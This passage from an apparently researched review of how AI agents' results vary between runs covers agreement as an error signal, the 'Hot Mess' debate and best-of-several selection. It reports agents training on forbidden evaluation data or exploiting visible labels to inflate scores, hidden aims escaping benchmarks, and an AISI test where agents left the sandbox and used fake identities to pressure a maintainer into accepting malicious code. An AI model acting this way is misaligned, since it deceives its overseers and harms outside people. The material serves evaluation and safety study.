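The standard deviation across the agents would be about 5.2 points, which gives the average a standard error of 5.2/√150 = 0.43 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0% to 2.7%. Neither group's answer is in this interval. More agents would narrow it but wouldn't remove the difference between the two measures, just as extra runs of a coding benchmark don't remove the effect of a machine's memory limit. The average also depends on which model did the work. If all the agents had split as the Codex agents did, 34 to one in favor of share volume, the same two answers would average −4.3%. It is more useful to report that dollar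 volume rose and share volume fell.

Averaging makes more sense when the specifications estimate the same quantity and differ only in minor details. Even then, counting every specification equally gives more weight to an agent that tries more of them. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's runs produced from 14 to 107 estimates.

Another way to get one answer is to tell every agent which specification to use. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the written method of one human team that had analyzed the soccer data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's result, so the details the team left out made little difference. This is a useful check on a published method, but it doesn't test the choices the team wrote down.

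Those choices can decide the result. In another published study that Gao and Xiao re-analysed, the treatment applied to whole areas, but the researchers had calculated their standard errors as if it varied at a finer level. Agents using the same method reproduced the original result, with a p-value below 0.001. When the agents accounted for the treatment being applied by area, the p-value for the same specification was 0.150. Across 176 specifications, 95% of the estimated effects were in the published direction, but only 3% were significant. Rerunning the original specification a thousand times would give almost no spread and would not reveal that the result's significance depended on these choices.

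Choosing the method before anyone sees the results still helps, because it stops an agent or its user from picking the specification with the most convenient answer. But the confidence interval from a specification chosen in advance covers only the uncertainty due to the data. In the immigration study, a typical specification had a 95% interval 0.014 wide, while the middle 95% of estimates across all specifications spanned 0.040.

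## Disagreement between runs as a sign of error

People usually ask an agent a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily tell when the agent is wrong. But they can run it again and see whether the answer changes. This variation between runs is signal when they are deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

The idea is older than agents. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, in which a model works through the same problem several times and the most common final answer wins. It raised accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points on problems such as arithmetic. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the spread of answers as a warning instead. Their method samples several answers and groups them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It then calculates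 the entropy

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c, which the share of answers with that meaning can estimate. If all the answers mean the same, H is zero. With natural logarithms, five answers that split three to two give 0.67, and five different answers give 1.61. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. They did not claim to catch an error that the model makes every time.

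Later work built on these ideas, including Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's scores for ambiguity and instability and Bouchard and Chauhan's comparisons of whole trajectories.

### Ten runs of each question

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta tested how well disagreement reveals an agent's mistakes. Four models each attempted 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each question came with ten short texts, two of them relevant, and the agent could search the titles, open a text or give its answer.

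The agreement score for a question is the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If seven of ten runs answer 1912, two answer 1921 and one answers 1920, the score is 0.7. Mehta also calculated the entropy of the answers and counted the different sequences of actions.

Researchers often judge a warning sign like this by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a warning sign that is no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose an agent gets two questions wrong, with disagreement of 0.6 and 0.2, and three right, with disagreement of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. That makes six pairs of one failure and one success. The failure at 0.6 is higher than all three successes, while the failure at 0.2 is higher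 than one, tied with one and lower than one. The AUROC is therefore (3 + 1.5)/6 = 0.75.

For comparison, Mehta asked three of the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each run. These results come from 100 questions with five runs each.

| Model | AUROC of agreement between runs | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.48 |

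The models' stated confidence was almost useless for spotting errors, and combining it with agreement didn't help. If about 20 of the 100 answers were wrong, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so Claude's gap on its own could be due to chance, though the other two gaps are more convincing.

An AUROC in this range still means many false alarms. On all 200 questions, the best rule for Claude had an AUROC of 0.62. Its published rates imply that it flagged 88 answers, catching 21 of the 33 wrong ones but also flagging 67 correct ones. Flagging 88 answers at random would have caught about 15 wrong ones. These figures slightly overstate how well the rule works, because Mehta picked the best rule for each model using the same questions.

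Much of the link between disagreement and error arises because some questions are harder than others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) separates a predictor's ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones from its ability to tell good runs of the same task from bad ones. An agreement score can only do the first, since all ten runs on a question share the same score. When Mehta controlled for how hard the four models found each question, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. This weakens the claim that inconsistency itself is associated with error, but a user who doesn't know which questions are hard can still treat disagreement as a warning.

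Watching only the start of the runs to save compute didn't work. Agreement on the agents' second action predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. The evidence is also limited to short question-answering runs. Mehta repeated part of the study on coding tasks but had success rates for only ten of them, so the coding results don't show whether agreement predicts a correct patch.

### Withholding an answer or voting on it

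A user with three answers can take a vote, or accept an answer only if all three runs agree. Mehta simulated both.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
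| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most two points, while withholding disputed answers added 6 to 14 for every model except Gemini.

Voting can hurt as well as help. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run has a probability p of being right. The probability that at least three of five runs are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This comes to 68% if p is 60%, and 32% if p is 40%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting doesn't raise the overall score, because the losses cancel the gains.

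An imaginary agent shows why withholding can work when voting doesn't. It faces three kinds of question, again with two possible answers each.

| Share of questions | One run is right | Most of three runs are right | All three are right | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 99.3% | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| All questions | 72.5% | 74.6% | 55.2% | 12.3% |

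Voting raises accuracy by two points. There is little room for improvement on the first group, and voting can't help on the second, where the agent is guessing. But guesses often disagree, so the unanimity rule withholds three quarters of its answers there. The agent then answers 67.5% of the questions and gets 55.2/67.5 = 82% of those right. Most of the remaining errors come from the last group, where the agent is reliably wrong.

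Voting works better when the wrong answers differ. If the right answer comes up in 40% of runs and six wrong answers come up in 10% each, a vote among five runs picks the right one about 60% of the time. This may be why self-consistency helped so much more on arithmetic, where there are many ways to get a sum wrong. Mehta argues that an agent's errors are more systematic because one bad search can send the rest of the run in the wrong direction. The small gains from voting fit this explanation, but the study didn't test it directly.

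Voting answers every question, so it doesn't compete directly with the unanimity rule, which withholds an answer when the runs disagree. In 100 questions, the rule would spare a Claude user about 11 wrong answers but also withhold 27 right ones, or 2.5 for each wrong answer avoided. Withholding answers at random would lose 4.4 right answers for each wrong one. For Llama, the rule withholds 1.4 right answers per wrong one, compared with 2.8 at random, which is a good trade if mistakes do serious harm. For Gemini the figures are 2.3 and 2.6, so the rule is hardly better than chance.

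### Wrong answers that agree

Gemini's three runs all gave the wrong answer on about 17% of questions, compared with about 7% for the other models. Gemini had both a wrong majority answer and no more than two different action sequences in ten runs on only 9% of questions, so at least about half of its unanimous errors involved more varied sequences. The number of different action sequences predicted Gemini's errors well (AUROC 0.78), but agreement between its answers did not.

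On the 36 hardest questions, consistent behavior usually accompanied an answer that was marked wrong. In 61 cases, a model used at most two different sequences of actions on one of these questions, and in 52 of them its majority answer was marked wrong. About 30% of those 52 were grading mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the expected answer was "Pasek & Paul". The rest were real errors that the model kept repeating.

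Bouchard and Chauhan found a more extreme case, in which agreement between runs predicted success worse than chance. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, tried 50 airline customer-service tasks four times each. It solved one task in all four attempts and failed 31 every time. Across their customer-service tasks, though, failed runs usually agreed less than successful ones. Pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 on one measure of agreement, while pairs of failed runs scored 0.40. Some failed runs still agree closely enough to look like successes.

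Agreement can fall as evidence improves. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) tested which of three actions best helps an agent recover from a failure, and whether two separate batches of attempts give the same winners. If every attempt fails, all three actions tie in both batches, which counts as perfect agreement. With four attempts per action instead of one, occasional successes broke the ties, and agreement fell by 0.04 to 0.32 while the success rate stayed about the same.

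Asking a second model helps reveal errors only if its mistakes differ from the first model's. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), AI judges had to find the step where an agent went wrong. Two judges from the GPT-6 family agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with GPT-5.5 or o3. The study concerns judges, but agents built on closely related models may also make the same mistakes.

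### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Statisticians divide error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this distinction to ask how highly capable AI will fail. An AI that consistently pursued an unintended goal would have a large bias, while one that behaved erratically, a "hot mess", would have a large variance. The researchers treat both kinds of error as signal and ask how much of each there is.

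They write

error = bias² + variance

and define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

where the sums run over all the questions in a set. A score of 0 means that the errors are the same in every run, and a score near 1 means that they are almost all inconsistent.

For coding tasks from SWE-bench, they recorded which of the benchmark's tests the agent's code passed. If a run scores 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, and the probability of passing is p, the average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − p. This total is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total, which for a single test is p. For a set of tests, it is the probability that a test that failed in one run will pass in another.

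A single test that the agent passes nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.9, and one that it fails nine times in ten has an incoherence of 0.1, so the measure tends to rise as an agent improves. On GAIA's Level 3, the search agents' incoherence would be 0.094/0.558 = 0.17 for GPT-5 and 0.044/0.934 = 0.05 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 would have a much higher incoherence even though it solved over six times as many of the questions.

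On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for each option, and the main analysis uses a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D:

error = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f)

Here y puts all the probability on the right answer, f holds the probabilities from one run, and f̄ is the average of f across runs, calculated on a logarithmic scale. The first term replaces the squared bias, and the second replaces the variance. Squared distances gave similar results.

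The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. Besides the coding tasks, they used science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, each sample also had different worked examples in its prompt, so some of the variance there comes from changes in the input.

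Their clearest finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason longer or take more actions. This was true both between questions that needed short and long reasoning and between runs of the same question. When they split a question's runs at the median length, the longer runs had higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget had a much weaker effect in the opposite direction, slightly reducing error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

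The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU, and their errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had smaller errors on average, but variance fell more slowly than bias, so it made up a larger share of their error.

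With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging up to 32 answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged but left the bias unchanged.

These results can be reconciled with Mehta's view that agents' errors are systematic, because the HotpotQA runs averaged only four to five steps, and Hägele and colleagues also found the most consistent errors in short runs. If errors keep getting less consistent as tasks get longer, repeated runs should catch a larger share of them, though neither study tested this.

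### The dispute over *The Hot Mess*

The paper drew objections as soon as it appeared. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argued that its definition of "incoherence" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model with almost no bias and only slightly more variance would count as highly incoherent while making hardly any errors. The score does not indicate whether such a model could pursue a harmful goal. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

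RobertM also disputed the finding on size, because in most of the experiments errors became more consistent in larger models or didn't change. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper, pointing out that two of the three settings in its main comparison showed a positive relationship between intelligence and incoherence. RobertM has the better case, because the only setting that measured ordinary language models gave the mixed result. The other two were the experiment with small models and a survey of people's opinions about AI systems, animals and organisations. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent.

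On the coding tests, more mistakes do not always mean more variance. If the chance of passing a test falls from 90% to 10%, its error-incoherence falls too. This contradicts a reader of RobertM's post, who called the finding on length trivial because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and therefore to more variance.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* makes a better objection, which is that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can, so the result may reflect the questions and not the models. This could well explain the difference between short and long runs on multiple-choice questions, but it is less clear how it would apply to code that has to pass a fixed set of tests. The cause matters less to someone deciding whether to repeat a run, because either way an error in an unusually long run is more likely to disappear the next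 time.

The most serious disagreement is about deception. RobertM objected that the paper assumes an AI won't hide its real aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that an AI that did so would consistently produce an outcome its developers didn't want, which is bias. That is true once the AI acts on those aims, but if it behaves well whenever researchers are measuring it, as RobertM pointed out, the tests won't record this bias. Low bias on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

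Knowing whether an error repeats also doesn't identify its cause. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of earlier information, one that never looks for the information it needs, and one that has the information and still makes a harmful choice. Any of these failures could be consistent or erratic. For example, an agent that never checks which order a customer means may refund the wrong one every time. The post suggests restoring the lost information just before the decision, then giving the agent a way to ask for more, and seeing which failures remain, but it reports no results.

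### What an extra run is worth

If a question has one right answer and two runs give different ones, at least one run is wrong, so an agent's average error rate is at least half the rate at which its runs disagree. The research agent that Zhai and colleagues tested gave different answers in 62% of pairs of runs, which means it was wrong at least 31% of the time. That minimum can be calculated without grading any answers. The agent's actual error rate was 76%. This reasoning doesn't apply when several answers are defensible, as with the AI analysts.

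Agreement sets no such limit on the error rate. It does show that the agent would probably give the same answer again, but even that takes more runs than people might expect. If an answer comes up in 37% of runs, three runs in a row will all give it 5% of the time. Three matching answers therefore only make it unlikely that the answer's true share of runs is below 37%. That figure rises to 55% with five matching answers, 74% with ten and 86% with 20.

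Someone has to check a sample of repeated answers to find out how often they are right. Unanimous answers were right 88% of the time for GPT-5 and 73% of the time for Gemini, and no one could have seen that difference from the answers alone. If the true rate is 88%, checking 100 unanimous answers would estimate it with a standard error of about three points. The estimate applies only to that agent and similar questions.

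Three runs cost three times as much as one, or about $0.03 to $0.15 per HotpotQA question at the prices Mehta gives. The user can save a little by stopping if the first two answers differ, which lowers the average from 3 runs to 2.8 for the imaginary agent with three kinds of question. Requiring five matching answers instead of three raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.1 points for Claude, Llama and GPT-5, and left 6 to 10 more questions per hundred unanswered. After three matching answers, the money is probably better spent on a check that doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the agent, such as a person or an unrelated model.

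Repeating a run is harder when the agent acts on the world. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical there because the world usually can't be reset between attempts. A shop that ran its refund agent three times on order A173 might pay the customer three times. To avoid this, the shop would have to stop each run before the payment and compare what the agent was about to do.

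## Fifty-two runs of one coding task: choosing a result and ranking agents

When an agent's result is a program, its user can often score the program instead of relying on agreement between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (September 2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used such a task to ask which agent is better and which of several results a team should keep. Variation between runs is noise when comparing agents, but it makes extra runs worth paying for when a team can score the results and keep the best one.

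The agent receives a working program that trains a model to predict whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight fields such as the carrier, the route and the departure time. It is allowed to train on 100,000 flights from 2005 and measure its progress on an evaluation file of 100,000 flights from 2006. After up to 40 experiments, it leaves its best version of the program. The researchers score that version on a holdout of a million other flights from 2006 that no agent sees.

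The score is the AUC, called AUROC in the previous section. It measures how often the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scores 0.7148. A gain of 0.01 means the model ranks one more pair of flights in every hundred correctly.

The researchers paired each of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. They ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same data, prompt and computing budget. Retraining some of the finished programs changed their scores by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from differences in what the agents had written.

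### Ranking the pairings

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules. Among the others, the average scores of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107.

This comparison exaggerates the differences between the pairings because it measures the gap between the highest and lowest averages against a standard deviation. The standard deviation of the six averages is about 0.0036. If we subtract the chance variation that remains in averages of about 50 runs, the choice of pairing accounts for less than a tenth of the total variance.

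Small comparisons are therefore unreliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared three runs of one pairing with three runs of another on the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting the widest gap between two scaffolds would take about 66 runs of each on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, 113 on GLM-5.3 Flash, and 39 on GLM-5.3, a larger model they tested next. They picked these gaps after seeing the results, so a comparison planned in advance could easily need more runs.

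The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average than GLM-5.3 Flash, a gain of 7.1 standard errors. The two sets of runs were a day apart on hosted servers, but a smaller same-day comparison showed a similar gain. Even so, a team that ran each model once would often have picked the model with the lower average.

The run-to-run standard deviation is 0.0104, so the difference between one run of each model has a standard deviation of 0.0104 × √2 = 0.0147. The smaller model wins if this difference falls below zero, which is 0.0091/0.0147 = 0.62 standard deviations below its average of 0.0091. Under a normal approximation, that happens 27% of the time. The same calculation works for each scaffold.

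| Scaffold | Gain from the larger model | Predicted wrong verdicts | Observed wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.0152 | 15% | 15% |
| Hermes | 0.0067 | 32% | 33% |
| OpenCode | 0.0055 | 35% | 35% |
| All three | 0.0091 | 27% | 28% |

Using the larger model raised the average more than twice as much in pi as in either of the other scaffolds. OpenCode had the highest average on GLM-5.3 Flash, and pi had the highest on the other two models, so the ranking of the scaffolds may depend on the model. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data and treat it as something to test again.

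A few runs are enough when the gap between agents is much larger than the spread across each agent's runs. In an earlier round of three runs per pairing, pi with DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.05 to $0.11 a run at list prices, while Claude Code with the same model cost $1.21 to $2.95. Most of the gap came from the server's cache, which supplied at least 97% of pi's input but at most 11% of Claude Code's.

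### Choosing the best of several runs

If a share F of single runs score below some value, the chance that k runs all score below it is Fᵏ. The median score of the best of three runs is the value at which F³ = 0.5, so F = 0.79 and the best of three typically beats 79% of single runs. The best of ten typically beats 93%. On a bell curve, these points are 0.82 and 1.50 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.0107, the gains over the average run would be 0.0088 and 0.0160.

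The measured gains were slightly smaller, at 0.0081 and 0.0136. The table gives holdout scores when a team makes several attempts, rejects any that broke the rules and keeps the one with the best score on the evaluation file.

| Attempts | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 |
| 5 | 0.7409 | 0.7526 | 0.7645 |
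| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 |

Going from one attempt to ten raises the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076, so the extra attempts mostly protect against a bad run. The gain is roughly proportional to the standard deviation, so an agent that wrote the same program every time would gain nothing from more attempts.

Three runs can be enough to choose a program yet far too few to rank two agents. A team choosing a program has to know how good each one is, and 100,000 flights measure that accurately. Within a pairing, the programs ranked almost identically on the evaluation file and the holdout (rank correlation 0.99). Ranking agents depends on each agent's average, which is hard to estimate from one program even when its score is exact. The HotpotQA users in the previous section had no accurate score for each answer, so they could only vote or withhold, and voting hardly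 helped.

On this task, running an agent again often helped more than finding the best agent. Three attempts with the weakest pairing of model and scaffold had a median of 0.7460, about the same as one attempt with the strongest (0.7462). Averaged over the scaffolds, three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash reached 0.7473, while one attempt with the larger GLM-5.3 reached 0.7482. At list prices, the three Flash attempts cost about $1.90 and the single GLM-5.3 attempt about $9.50, excluding reasoning tokens and cache discounts. The selection method was chosen after the runs were scored, so a fresh test could show a smaller benefit from repeated attempts.

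### When the best score breaks the rules

The ten runs that broke the rules included the seven highest-scoring of all 312 runs. The best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. In five of the ten, the agent had added the evaluation file to its training data, and these runs scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. In the other five, which scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036, the program calculated features from the batch of flights it was supposed to score. For example, it might count how many flights in the batch leave from the same airport, which makes the prediction for one flight depend on the others in the batch.

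Suppose a team keeps the highest score without checking the code, and a run that breaks the rules always beats one that doesn't. With k runs drawn at random from the 312, the chance of keeping a rule-breaker is

1 − (302/312)ᵏ

which is 9% for three runs and 28% for ten. Three of the ten rule-breakers did not reach the top, so this is a little too high. Counting only the seven that did gives 7% and 20%. The danger also depends on the pairing. Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash broke the rules in five of its 52 runs, which would give 26% and 64%, while two of the pairings never broke them. Each extra attempt improves the best legitimate result and also makes it more likely that the winner isn't legitimate.

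The median does not reveal this. For the best of three attempts, it would have been 0.7499 without any check instead of 0.7493.

A hidden test doesn't always expose a shortcut either. It did in *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which first gave two agents a small prediction task with the evaluation labels in plain view. In every run, the agent used those labels to reach a perfect public score, but its accuracy on hidden data stayed near 81%. In the flight study, however, the runs that trained on the evaluation file also did well on the hidden holdout. The extra flights came from the same year as the holdout, so the improvement may be real, even though the rules prohibited training on that file.

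Someone therefore has to inspect the programs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka traced the evaluation labels and the scored batch through all the code and read every suspicious case, though they would have missed a kind of violation they weren't looking for. They recommend preventing violations where possible. If the labels sit behind a service that only returns a score, no agent can train on them. A tester can also change the other flights in a batch and see whether a flight's prediction changes. The check has to come before the ranking, and it excludes few results. About 97% of the runs passed, so three attempts almost always included at least one that did.

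Rule-breaking was much more common in other tests. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 13 models 34 machine-learning tasks. For up to 30 rounds, they reported the public score after each round and asked for a better one. The agents exploited the labels in 403 of 1,326 runs. In a separate test, explicitly telling agents not to do this cut the rate from 100% to 8.3%. In *DeltaML-Bench*, Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) flagged up to 47.9% of runs with one scaffold and none with their own. They did not measure how often their checks missed a violation or flagged an innocent run.

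At rates like these, rule-breaking changes the averages as well as the top scores. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

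Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an attempt to exploit the test. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an attempt only if the agent's commands show that purpose, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. Language models read every run in the benchmark, and a person checks each violation before it counts.

### The same programs a year later

The evaluation file and the holdout both came from 2006. To see whether the improvements would last, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the programs exactly as before and scored them on a million flights from 2007.

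| Difference in AUC | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Spread between the six pairing averages | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
| Gain from keeping the best of three | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |

About a third of the agents' improvement on the 2006 flights remained on the 2007 flights. No program that followed the rules scored below the starting program on the 2006 flights, but 33 of 446 did on the 2007 flights.

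The benefit of choosing the best run shrank because the programs differed less on the 2007 flights and because a program's rank in 2006 only weakly predicted its rank in 2007. Within a pairing, the correlation between the two years was 0.38. If the scores follow a bell curve, a run that is 0.82 standard deviations above average in 2006 should be about 0.38 × 0.82 = 0.31 standard deviations above average in 2007. With a 2007 standard deviation of 0.0060, that is a gain of 0.31 × 0.0060 = 0.0019, close to the measured 0.0022.

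More attempts would not solve this problem, because each would also be tuned to 2006. A team can reduce it by choosing on the most recent data available, and can measure what remains by keeping some later data for a final test. The researchers did not investigate why the gains shrank. The scores are also weak evidence of how well delays could be forecast, because the departure times in the data are actual ones, not scheduled ones. A flight listed as leaving in the early morning may be an evening flight that left very late.

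With about 50 usable runs, a pairing's average on this task has a standard error of around 0.0015. But all the runs are of this one task, so we can't estimate from them how the pairings would compare on other tasks.

Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found a similar pattern on other tasks. It ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. With the same model, pass rates differed by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. This supports the finding that scaffolds can differ far more in cost than in quality. It doesn't show whether a standard deviation close to 0.0107, or a similar benefit from a third attempt, would appear elsewhere.

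### Variation at the edge of an agent's ability

Keeping the best of several runs helps only if the runs differ. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they differ most on tasks at the edge of what an agent can do. On an easy task, every run finds the best solution, and on a hopeless one, every run fails in much the same way. On tasks in between, some runs make more progress than others.

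They tested this with a puzzle called MAX-3-SAT, whose difficulty is easy to adjust. The puzzle has a number of variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Random guessing fails one condition in eight, because all three parts have to come out wrong. Three small Qwen models attempted puzzles with between 10 and 100,000 variables, with 8 to 32 runs of each combination of model and size. The researchers scored each run by

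h = (u_random − u_agent) / (u_random − u_ref)

where u is the number of unsatisfied conditions and u_ref is the result of a strong conventional solver. With 600 conditions, random guessing leaves about 75 unsatisfied. If the solver leaves 5 and the model leaves 40, h is 35/70 = 0.5.

The scores varied little where a model averaged near 0 or 1, and most where it averaged about 0.5. A curve fitted to the results peaked at 0.497.

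Part of this result follows from arithmetic. If a score between 0 and 1 averages a, its variance can't exceed a(1 − a), which is the variance of pass-or-fail results with the same average, so the variance has to be small when a is near 0 or 1. The researchers also fitted a quadratic curve, and any quadratic that is zero at 0 and at 1 peaks at exactly 0.5, so the location of the peak is weak evidence.

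The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that runs in the middle differ, since every run could have scored exactly 0.5. Nor does it guarantee that three models of different sizes fall on the same curve. They did, which suggests that the spread depends on how hard the puzzle is for the particular model. The search agents' results fit this idea. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 solved nearly half, and its runs disagreed more often than those of GPT-4o, which nearly always failed. Cai and colleagues expect the variation to persist as models improve, because people will give them harder problems, but this experiment can't test that.

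This variation is a signal for someone training a model. *VCRL* (2025) describes a method that uses it to select training problems. If the model solves a problem in all 16 attempts, or in none, the problem is too easy or too hard for the model to learn much from it. An even split means the problem is at the limit of the model's current ability.

Cai and colleagues also looked at whether agents can use the variation during a run. They studied 13 research and engineering tasks that took hours or days. On one task, eight runs of the same agent finished with scores from 68.3 to 100.0. The lower-scoring runs stayed behind even after much more computing, apparently because each kept refining its early ideas. On a scale from 0 for the worst result on a task to 1 for the best, one long run averaged 0.47, while the best of four shorter runs with the same total budget averaged 0.54.

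Their own method, fork-and-flush, averaged 0.78. It starts four copies of the agent and continues with the one that scores highest. When a third of the budget is used, and again at two thirds, it makes four copies of the current files, gives each to an agent with an empty conversation, and continues from the best of the four. On 11 of the tasks, a single run averaged 0.45, copying without clearing the conversation averaged 0.57, clearing without copying 0.55, and both together 0.71.

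These averages come from about five runs of each method per task, and the scale can make small differences look large. On a task about placing relay stations, the raw averages were 72.59 for a single run, 72.74 for the best of four and 72.81 for fork-and-flush. Fork-and-flush also picks the highest-scoring copy three times in each run. If a winning copy had broken a rule, every later copy would inherit its files, so a team using the method would have to check for violations before each choice.

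## Rare harmful actions in repeated safety tests

Safety testers look for the rule-breaking runs that a team seeking the best program can discard. They want to know whether an agent ever does something harmful, and how often, so one harmful run among hundreds of harmless ones is signal.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI made 122 runs with seven models, and in 10 of them an agent went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

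The test conditions were unusual. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without leaving the permitted network. OpenAI points out in its account that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

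### Why testers count runs

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give 15.6%, but that isn't the percentage of runs with such actions, because one run can contain several. The number of actions also depends on how a reader divides up the trajectory, since three fake accounts could count as one action or three. Actions in the same run also aren't independent, because an agent that creates one fake identity to pressure a maintainer can easily go on to create another. UK AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from a single line of activity by one agent.

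For a rate this low, a good choice of confidence interval is the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate θ that lies close enough to the observed rate p, where "close enough" means within 1.96 of the standard errors that θ itself implies:

(p − θ)² ≤ z² × θ(1 − θ)/n, with z = 1.96

Solving for θ gives the two ends of the interval:

θ = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.082 and n = 122, this is (0.0977 ± 0.0512)/1.0315, or 4.5% to 14.4%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 3.3% to 13.1%. It fails when there are no harmful runs, because the interval then has zero width.

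Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, but these were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If some of the ten runs went wrong only because an earlier one had, the interval is too narrow.

The 8.2% also combines very different models. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

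| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
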